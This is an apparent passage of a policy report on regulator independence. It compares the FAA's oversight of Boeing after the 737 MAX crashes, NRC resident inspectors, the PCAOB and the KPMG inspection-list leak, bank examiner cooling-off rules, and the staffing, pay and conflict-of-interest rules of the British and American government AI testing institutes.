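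House investigators named "conflicted representation" as one of five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In his 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general was still unsure that the FAA could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations.

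### Reviewers from nine foreign regulators

In 2019 the FAA needed people who understood airliner certification but had not certified the MAX. It set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review under Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The FAA chose only staff who had played no part in certifying the MAX.

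Foreign regulators were a good source of reviewers because they do the same kind of work for other governments. They still had ties, since several oversee manufacturers that compete with Boeing, and Europe's agency had itself reviewed the MAX before the crashes. But Boeing did not pay any of them or control their careers, and a bias shared by all nine regulators is hard to imagine.

The team met three times between May and September 2019, for four weeks in total. It spent two of those weeks on certification records held by Boeing, and Boeing took staff off its effort to return the aircraft to service so they could answer the team's questions. The charter did not require consensus, so the team published a compilation of members' recommendations, grouped under 12 headings.

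Some findings depended on these members' experience. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷). To meet the limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) probability that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions at the time. This allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The team thought Boeing had misused the 1 in 1,000 figure, which came from guidance for choosing flight tests. Someone who had never assessed an airliner might have checked the multiplication and missed the problem.

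The team had no maintenance specialists, so it gave no verdict on whether the design was suitable for maintenance crews. The FAA also excluded it from the decision to let the MAX fly again, and had a separate group of independent safety, system and flight-test experts review the redesigned software, as described in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Outsiders took the foreign regulators' work seriously. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called their work a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among aviation authorities.

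### The 2020 law and its expert panel

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning ordinary company duties that conflict with the FAA work. The FAA gained the power to approve new unit members. For critical design features, it must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings that the design meets the rules. The law also required the FAA to build its own expertise in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, and to make manufacturers adopt formal safety management systems.

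Congress also ordered an outside review of safety culture at companies like Boeing, and wrote the list of reviewers into the law.

| Members | Seats | Main ties |
|---|---|---|
| FAA staff | 5 | One managed the FAA office that oversaw Boeing |
| NASA staff | 2 | Worked for neither Boeing nor the FAA |
| Union representatives | 6 | Two unions represent Boeing workers and two represent FAA staff |
| Airline employees | 4 | All four airlines fly Boeing aircraft |
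| Staff of other companies with ODAs | 4 | Their employers rely on the same system of delegation |
| University engineers | 2 | One had lost his sister in the Ethiopian crash |
| Lawyer | 1 | Could not have worked for Boeing in the previous ten years |

Congress barred only the panel's lawyer from having recently worked for Boeing. For the other seats, it relied on a mix of competing interests, which made the panel much easier to staff than one whose members had no ties to the industry. The panel still took more than two years to hold its first meeting, in March 2023.

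The panel's 24 members signed non-disclosure agreements with both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing gave them more than 4,000 pages, all marked proprietary. The agreements stopped members from using assistants to review the pages and kept proprietary information out of the published report. The panel sent every request through two Boeing contacts. It held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

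Even with these limits, the panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety. Boeing had reorganised its ODA, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish unit members through salary decisions and layoff rankings. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to their old ones. FAA employees also described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the company's unit members, without consulting either.

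The panel relied mostly on qualitative evidence and gave no figure for how many unit members had experienced retaliation. But it interviewed people ranging from assembly workers to senior executives, and Boeing, when asked, did not produce measurements showing that its reforms worked. Koenig's Associated Press report (2024) opened with the disconnect and the fear of retaliation. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

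### Boeing gets its authority back

After the crashes, the FAA left Boeing's ODA in place but took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. FAA inspectors issued these certificates for every new 737 MAX from November 2019 and for every new 787, which had production defects, from 2022. The agency tried to return the job to Boeing in 2023, but the inspector general found that the FAA had no objective criteria for doing so. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

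The FAA made a more careful attempt in September 2025, a few months after renewing Boeing's ODA for three years. FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit members issued certificates in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that after eight months the two groups had comparable production quality findings, and Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026. The FAA continues to inspect and audit Boeing's production.

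This was a sensible test, and a reviewed firm seldom faces a direct comparison with its regulator. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the agency was comparing them with its own staff. The test also covered only finished aircraft, so it could not show whether unit members would stand up to their managers over a new design, the stage at which MCAS went wrong.

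### The arguments for and against delegation

The 2019 review team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved. It noted that most aviation authorities delegate because this gives them access to a pool of expertise. The safety record offers some support, since airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide in the five years before the review, although pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit. Ending delegation would also bring back the staffing problem. If the FAA hired 10,000 certification specialists, many would have to come from manufacturers.

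However, a unit member who refuses an approval may suffer for it later, and the regulator can lose the ability to recognize a wrong approval. The MAX also undermines the idea that the firm with the most expertise will use it well. Under Boeing's own instructions for safe design, engineers were to try to remove a hazard before relying on pilots to deal with it, but the review team found that Boeing had not followed these instructions with MCAS.

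To prevent this, the FAA needed enough engineers to examine the most important systems themselves and a way to identify those systems, but it did not need to match Boeing's expertise. Some other authorities publish criteria for what a manufacturer must show them, based on how critical or novel a feature is and on past experience. The review team thought MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed in important ways from the version on an earlier Boeing tanker. Regulators using such criteria still depend on the manufacturer to report changes, and the documents Boeing submitted never made the expansion of MCAS clear.

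## Nuclear and audit inspectors: rules for staff who change sides

A regulator whose staff can watch a company's work every day relies less on what the company chooses to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has kept inspectors at them since the late 1970s. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies borrow from this programme, though he doubts that those evaluators would be independent. Some nuclear inspectors used to work in the industry, and most live near the plant they watch. Finding independent inspectors is harder for the regulator of US auditors, because most people who can judge the audit of a large company learned how at an audit firm. Both regulators accept that people will change sides, and they set rules about when and how.

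### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. According to the NRC, some came from the US Navy's nuclear programme, some from the nuclear industry and some straight from college. Most have a degree in engineering or science. The NRC then trains them, and a board of at least three examiners tests whether they can apply their training to situations they are likely to meet at a plant. Every three years, inspectors take a refresher course on their type of reactor.

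The NRC's training can turn a graduate with no industry ties into a qualified inspector. Reactors change slowly, so a course can cover most of what an inspector needs. A course on frontier training runs would go out of date much faster.

Under the NRC manual chapter *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July 2026, a site with one or two reactors has two resident inspectors and a site with three has three. A site should not go more than three working days in a row without a qualified inspector. The inspectors at each site must also spend at least 50 hours a year there at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the plant can't predict.

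Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch operators and repairs, read logbooks and talk to employees who have safety concerns. They see only a small sample of the plant's work, which they choose according to risk. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices and headquarters cover subjects that need deeper knowledge, so a resident inspector only needs to know enough to notice when something is wrong.

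The nuclear industry pays for much of the NRC's work because the law requires the agency to recover its budget, as far as practicable, through fees on the companies and people it serves. But a plant can't choose its inspectors or withhold the fee if it dislikes a finding, so the fees put much less pressure on inspectors than a company's contract puts on its evaluator.

The NRC publishes its inspection reports, but they vary in detail. The agency's internal watchdog, NRC OIG (2025), found that inspectors had an unclear standard for which documents to list as evidence. It also found that one inspector had reviewed an emergency generator but listed no documents for that review in the report, so an outside reader could not tell what the review was based on.

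### How long an inspector may stay

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a plant's owner or its employees. Inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and their managers must assess their objectivity in writing every year. The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about existing relationships with plant staff or contractors.

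The main safeguard is a limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant, and the NRC has loosened it because the posts are hard to fill. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC originally planned to move inspectors at least every five years. It had not yet forced anyone to move because it feared that many would resign. Government allowances didn't cover the full cost of moving, and inspectors stood to lose an average of $7,700 each.

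NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that resident inspectors had less experience than in the past and that a growing share had left in each of the previous four years (NRC, 1997). In 1998 the NRC limited inspectors' postings to seven years. Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners, argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that forcing inspectors to move every seven years made it hard to recruit and keep them. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) reports that the commissioners agreed to a ten-year limit that September. They also opened the job to people with physical science backgrounds and told managers to let inspectors work from home for up to three years after a posting, so that they don't have to move immediately.

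If 150 inspectors all stayed as long as the rules allowed, about 21 would have to move each year under a seven-year limit and 15 under a ten-year limit. The longer limit would leave about six fewer posts to fill each year, but it would also give each inspector three more years in which to grow close to the plant. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of whether the change helps recruitment, but not of whether it harms objectivity.

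An inspector general's investigation showed how a shortage of candidates can also weaken the rules on returning to a plant. Someone complained that an inspector had finished a posting at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then taken a second posting at a neighbouring plant run by the same owner. In 2024 the NRC had changed its manual to let senior managers approve repeat postings, even without a different job in between, and they could consider whether other qualified candidates were available.

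The inspector general concluded that the posting was within the rules but that the NRC's guidance on objectivity was inconsistent and could make its staff appear to have conflicts of interest. The current manual requires at least four years in other assignments before an inspector returns, and the regional head must write down the reasons. Managers may still take a shortage of candidates into account.

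### Shares, jobs and vacancies

The NRC bars certain employees from owning securities in nuclear companies on a list it updates every year. Within about a year, 11 employees reported owning some. The inspector general found no evidence that any of them had worked substantially on matters involving those companies, and the NRC had them sell. A ban like this is a small burden for an engineer, who can invest in plenty of other companies. For a former AI developer employee whose savings are mostly in unlisted shares, the same rule could mean giving up the job.

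The NRC's limits on postings govern moves between plants and set no waiting period for an inspector who wants to work for a plant's owner. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest statute that covers the biosecurity board, also applies to inspectors while they are discussing a job. They may take the job, but after they leave the NRC, another federal law permanently forbids them to represent others before the government on specific matters they worked on personally and substantially.

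Senior NRC managers, like plant inspectors, can get too close to industry. In August 2019 NRC managers met privately with industry representatives and discussed experiments on high-energy arc faults, which are violent electrical failures that can start fires. The representatives raised concerns about the test procedures and asked the NRC to stop the experiments, and a manager ordered a halt the same day. The NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. The inspector general found that the undocumented contacts had influenced the decision to stop. Limits on how long inspectors stay at a plant could not have prevented this, because the people involved were senior managers.

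Staffing is the other weak point. In 2023 the NRC took an average of 148 days to hire someone, against a federal target of 80, and a third of its staff were eligible to retire. Its staff left at no higher a rate than in the rest of the government, so the shortage came mainly from slow hiring after years of limited recruitment. These figures cover the whole agency, not only resident inspectors.

The NRC tracks the share of resident inspector days lost to vacant posts. At a plant with two posts, a 148-day vacancy would leave 148 of the year's 730 inspector days uncovered, or about 20%. The NRC can reduce these gaps by sending a successor up to a year early, but it then pays two people for one post.

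### The audit regulator and its accountants

US audit firms used to review one another's work. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's five members. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two chairs the board, they must have been out of accounting practice for at least five years before the appointment. Members work full-time and may not take money from an audit firm, except fixed retirement payments.

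The PCAOB's limit on accountants applies only to its five members, who set policy and vote on penalties. Its inspectors need to know auditing well, and many come from the firms they inspect. An inspector who joins from a big audit firm must cut financial ties to it, apart from a fixed pension, and cannot inspect that firm for a time. The PCAOB can compete for such people on pay because it is a private nonprofit outside the federal pay scale. For years even its ordinary members earned more than $500,000 a year.

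The rules for people who leave are weaker. Sarbanes-Oxley bars former board members from practising before the board for one year and lets the board bar former staff for up to a year. Such a bar stops them from representing a firm in its dealings with the board, but an inspector can still join a big audit firm immediately after leaving.

The PCAOB is not a government agency, so its staff are not federal employees and section 208 does not apply to them. Its own ethics code instead requires staff to stand aside from matters involving a firm they are negotiating to join.

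### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year by examining the files from some of their audits. It keeps the selection secret until shortly before each inspection, because a firm that knew which audits to expect could tidy up the files. KPMG, one of the four biggest firms, had done badly in these inspections. According to prosecutors, it received about twice as many criticisms in 2014 as its competitors and hired people from the PCAOB to help it improve.

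In the spring of 2015 Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on KPMG's inspections, joined the firm as a partner and brought confidential files with him. Senior partners soon asked him which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, and he told them. Prosecutors said one of the partners, Thomas Whittle, told Sweet he was most valuable to KPMG at that moment and would soon be less valuable.

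Cynthia Holder, who had led inspections at the PCAOB, joined KPMG later that year. She stayed in touch with Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader still at the PCAOB. In March 2016 Wada gave her the list of KPMG audits due for inspection, and she passed it to Sweet, who shared it with his superiors. KPMG staff then went back over some of the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. Early in 2017 Wada, whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion, leaked the next list and sent Holder his résumé. That February a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported the leak.

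KPMG dismissed the head of its US audit practice and several others in April 2017. In January 2018 prosecutors charged Sweet, Holder, Wada and three KPMG partners: Whittle, David Britt and David Middendorf, who was in charge of audit quality. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. The judge later sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months.

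In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty. The penalty also covered cheating by KPMG auditors on internal training exams, which some of them did after the firm had been caught with the inspection lists.

The wire fraud charges depended on treating the lists as the PCAOB's property. In a December 2022 case about leaked Medicare payment plans, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws. Prosecutors accepted that this undermined the KPMG verdicts, and in 2023 the courts threw out the convictions of Middendorf and Wada. KPMG's penalty stood because it was based on the SEC's power to discipline accountants for improper professional conduct.

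A one-year ban on joining an inspected firm would have blocked part of this scheme, because Sweet's knowledge of the 2015 selections would have been useless by the spring of 2016, as Whittle's alleged remark implies. The ban would not have stopped Wada, who leaked both lists while he still worked for the PCAOB. It might have made a job at KPMG less attractive to him, but the PCAOB also needed to limit who could see the complete list and check who had opened it.

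### Bank examiners and audit partners

US banking law has the kind of ban that the PCAOB lacked. Congress passed it in 2004, after the official who led the government's supervision of Riggs Bank in Washington left to work for the bank. A senior examiner who has had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in government may not take a paid job there, or with its parent company, for one year after leaving. Examiners who break the rule can be fined up to $250,000 and banned from the industry for up to five years. The head of the agency can waive the rule in writing. The rule doesn't cover junior examiners, and a senior examiner can go straight to a different bank.

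Sarbanes-Oxley also regulates audit firms' staff. The lead partner on an audit must hand over after five years and, under SEC rules, stay away from that client for another five. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, or takes a similar post, the firm can't audit that company until a year has passed. This rule penalizes the firm, which loses a client, and so gives it a reason to watch where its staff go.

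### What the rules prevent and what they cost

| Rule | What it prevents | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year limit at a nuclear plant | Long familiarity with one plant's staff | High: families must move, and the NRC has struggled to fill posts |
| Ban on nuclear shares | A direct gain from a lenient decision | Low: staff can invest elsewhere |
| Two accountants on a board of five | Control of the regulator by the profession | Low: it affects only five seats |
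| One-year bar on practising before the PCAOB | Former staff using their contacts on a firm's behalf | Low: they can still take the job |
| One-year ban for senior bank examiners | A job as a reward for leniency, and the use of fresh inside knowledge | Moderate for the few it covers |
| Five-year limit for lead audit partners | Long familiarity with one client | Moderate: small firms have few replacements |

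There is direct evidence of drawbacks only for the limit on nuclear postings, and even there, pay, small-town life and slow hiring probably explain some of the vacancies. The other ratings are judgements based on how many people each rule covers and what those people must give up.

Restrictions on changing sides burden staff less when they can still work elsewhere. A senior bank examiner barred from one bank can apply to thousands of others, and a PCAOB inspector barred from KPMG would still have three firms of similar size to choose from. Someone who leaves a job reviewing frontier AI has only a handful of developers to apply to, and a ban covering all of them would keep a specialist out of the field for a year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect developers' secrets, but the same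 terms could deter the experts whom reviewers most need to hire. Paying people during the ban would reduce the burden, and it would cost far less than moving inspectors and their families around the country, since few people would be under a ban at any given time.

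## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

When the British and American governments each set up an institute in late 2023 to test frontier AI models, they faced much the same shortage of outside experts as the audit regulator. The British institute has since hired senior researchers from the leading developers, at about double the usual civil service salary. The American institute has some equally strong people but much less money and no permanent director, and in the summer of 2026 it stopped publishing its reports on how safe models are.

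The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The American institute started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By the autumn of 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both institutes test models, often shortly before release, but neither has the legal power to stop a training run.

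### Budgets and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At $195,200, the top salary NIST has offered a research scientist there, that would pay about 51 people and leave nothing for computers, benefits or offices.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding higher, at about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* leaves out the loan and makes the British budget about eight times as large. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. (Transformer's main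 funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, which also pays for a good deal of AI safety work.)

Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the US might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, assuming regular audits that no law yet requires. But CAISSI can only have dozens of staff, and it isn't growing. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September 2026, describes six teams, covering subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and frontier models, and none was hiring.

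Congress may give the centre more money. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the figure should be closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him at a hearing in July that the centre could use more money, and that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector.

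### Pay against the civil service norm

AISI gets around civil service pay limits by adding a "technical talent allowance" to each base salary. The base salary follows the ordinary scale, and the allowance roughly doubles it. The table combines AISI's figures with those in *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an AISI job advert copied by IT Jobs Watch.

| AISI level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
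|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £19,900 at the top two levels. A senior researcher can therefore earn well above the starting salary of around £80,000 for a deputy director, the lowest rank of the senior civil service.

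CAISSI's pay scale is not obviously worse than AISI's. *Apply on USAJobs*, a NIST notice from December 2025, offered a research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200. AISI's top salary is $188,500 at $1.30 to the pound. Individual pay explains little of the gap between the two institutes. Britain can afford many more posts. It can also fill them from a wider pool, because CAISSI employs only US citizens, while AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas.

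Someone who joins either institute from a developer gives up future share grants and, if they are mid-career, may take a large pay cut. Those who join anyway presumably care about the work or expect it to help their careers.

### Where the staff came from

AISI says its team includes senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as research director in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The interim director appointed in September 2025 came from government, where he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency.

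This is good evidence that a government can recruit from inside the developers, but weaker evidence that AISI could judge a training run. Job adverts don't give numbers, and a former DeepMind employee may have worked on policy or on small research models. AISI also mostly tests models that developers have already trained.

Staff hired from developers already know people there. In an advert for the team that attacks models' safeguards, AISI tells applicants that they may work with outside teams from Anthropic and OpenAI. A tester who used to work at one of those companies could therefore look for flaws in a former colleague's work with that colleague's help. This arrangement is efficient for finding flaws, but it puts the tester in a bad position to tell the public that the company shouldn't go ahead.

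The American centre has fewer such people, but one of them, Paul Christiano, is its head of AI safety. He used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models, which means making them behave as their developers intend. His career shows how small the field is. In 2023 he was on the advisory board of the British taskforce that became AISI. Until he joined the US government in 2024, he was also a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

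### The first chair's investments

Britain had to decide almost immediately how to handle shares in AI companies. In June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed dozens of AI start-ups, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier he had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow down the race towards very powerful AI.

Hogarth reportedly agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models AISI would later test, or that work on their safety. He did not have to stop investing altogether. This was a sensible arrangement because it removed the holdings most likely to gain from a lenient test and let the government keep a chair who knew the industry and its founders.

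Hogarth's stakes were investments he had chosen as part of a wide portfolio. The same remedy would be harder to apply to a researcher whose savings are mostly in one developer's unlisted shares.

### Later jobs

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested under her. Nothing suggests that she had favored the company. But the institute's staff could then see that a developer would hire a former government tester, and cooling-off periods are meant to address that prospect.

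US law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer more than whom they may work for. Former CAISI staff, like former nuclear inspectors, may never represent others before the government on specific matters they worked on as officials. This ban would not stop a tester from joining a developer to help prepare its next model for the tests.

Britain's rules have the same gap. Civil servants may need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, and the usual condition is a ban on lobbying. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, took paid advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The appointments watchdog approved the roles on condition that he not lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office. The conditions for a research scientist can be even lighter, since the rules were written mainly for senior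 officials.

Both governments also rely on short appointments. Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and NIST advertised one research post as extendable for up to four years. Short appointments keep testers' knowledge current, which matters when training methods change every few months. But they also mean that most testers will soon be looking for work in a field with a few large employers.

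A ban on joining any developer for a year would probably empty both institutes. A narrower rule, modelled on the one for senior bank examiners, could bar a lead tester from joining any developer whose models they had tested in the past year. This might still rule out every major employer. To avoid that, AISI or CAISI would have to split its testers into teams that each dealt with only one or two developers, and CAISI is too small to do that.

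### Four days as director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

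Concern about a director's former employer is legitimate in principle. A director who had recently left Anthropic would oversee tests of its models and its rivals' models, and he might favour Anthropic or be harsh on the others. But ethics officials could have dealt with this before the appointment by ordinary means, such as having him sell his shares and recuse himself from Anthropic's cases. If the real reason was dislike of Anthropic, other researchers would learn that working for a developer the government dislikes can end a government career.

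Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned after three months. He had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, so he had no obvious ties to a developer. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the centre's acting director since Fall left. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

Ordinary staff are also exposed to political pressure. The NIST research post had a one-year trial period, after which the employee would lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". A new tester who found a serious problem in a favoured company's model would have to report it before the agency had decided whether to keep them. By contrast, the professors on the biosecurity board could lose their seats but kept their university posts.

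New staff must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and every year after that, on the same kind of form that advisory committee members use. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, applies to them in full.

### What developers agree to

Developers voluntarily let both institutes test their models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, responsible for arranging voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow tests before and after release. The government also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match instructions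 from the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick.

Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how long a tester gets with a model, which versions the developer provides, or whether the developer may comment on the findings before anyone else sees them.

AISI depends just as much on the developers' goodwill. It says it tests leading models before release and works with the companies to improve them, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model. The British government has also signed broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover areas such as investment and the use of AI in public services. A minister who wants a developer to build a data centre in Britain has a reason to prefer a test report that draws little attention.

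Developers publish some of AISI's findings. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. The American centre may have found less because it has fewer people, or it may have reported its findings privately. The documents show that a well-funded institute with no legal powers can get its results into developers' publications, presumably because the developers find them useful.

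CAISSI has had more trouble influencing its own government, where nobody is required to heed its advice. It had apparently tested the model days before the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests had little influence.

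That June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of the month, so the ban either came later or did not cover foreign models. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI, meanwhile, was lobbying for the centre to get more money and support. Companies don't usually do this for their examiners, but a weak examiner is of limited use to a company that wants the public to believe its test results.

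In the autumn, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters say closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money, and they have a point, given how little notice the centre got over Mythos. But it would lose that influence if its test results stopped suiting the president.

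CAISI also has conflicting purposes. Its official tasks include testing American models for danger and helping American technology avoid "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. One US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department for a similar reason, since the Commerce Department exists to promote growth.

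### Which employers may lend staff to the US government

Secondments could bring in people who won't leave their jobs for good. The main American law on them, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, lets federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, national laboratories and some nonprofits. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The home employer can keep paying the person while the agency refunds some or all of the cost, so a professor can work for the government without losing tenure or salary.

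Private companies aren't eligible, so CAISI can use the act to borrow a computer scientist from Berkeley but not an engineer from Google. It may also be unable to borrow from an evaluator such as METR, because a nonprofit qualifies only if its main functions include certain kinds of advice or research for governments or universities.

Another federal law makes it a crime for a company to pay or top up a federal employee's salary for government work. This rules out the simplest arrangement, in which a developer keeps an engineer on full pay while she spends a year at CAISSI.

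The law exempts special government employees, the status that members of the biosecurity board hold. An engineer with this status could keep her job and company salary while working for the government up to 130 days a year, which would be enough to follow one training run from start to finish. But section 208 treats her employer's financial interests as her own, so she couldn't review that company, even on unpaid leave, if she had a right to return. She could review a rival, but the rival would then have to show its most valuable secrets to a competitor's employee.

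The Pentagon has a separate power to borrow staff directly from companies, which continue to pay them. But the law forbids borrowed staff to see trade secrets or other private information that would be commercially valuable to their employer, and almost everything a reviewer would need to see of a rival's training run is information of that kind.

CAISI has other ways to bring people in. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and joint projects with nonprofits, and one CAISI team takes part in a fellowship program run through the National Academies. These routes, like the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, work best for academics, few of whom have seen a frontier training run from the inside.

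### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force, which aims to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years. Most are early in their careers, with salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, can also nominate experienced staff, who take leave and become federal employees.

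At the launch, officials reportedly indicated that recruits would not generally have to sell their shares. That makes recruitment much easier, but section 208 still applies. Federal rules exempt small holdings in publicly traded companies, traditionally up to $15,000 when a decision concerns a particular company. The exemption doesn't apply to shares in a private company, however small the holding.

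Suppose a recruit on leave from a privately owned developer keeps $400,000 of its shares. He can fix the tax agency's software without difficulty. If he moves to CAISI, he can't help test his old company's model, and he may have to stay out of tests of its closest rivals, because their success or failure could affect the value of his shares. The scheme therefore suits most government work but would be a poor source of reviewers for frontier training.

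The Tech Force also creates a tie to its partner companies, which have promised to consider its graduates for jobs. This is a large part of the appeal for young engineers. Regulators elsewhere worry about officials who hope for a future job in industry, and the government has organised a programme that gives the same hope to people who expect to apply to the partners after two years of service.

### Waivers for AI officials

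Officials outside advisory committees can also get a waiver to work on a matter despite a conflicting investment, but the test differs from the one for the biosecurity board. The person who appointed the official must find that the investment is too small to be likely to affect the official's judgement.

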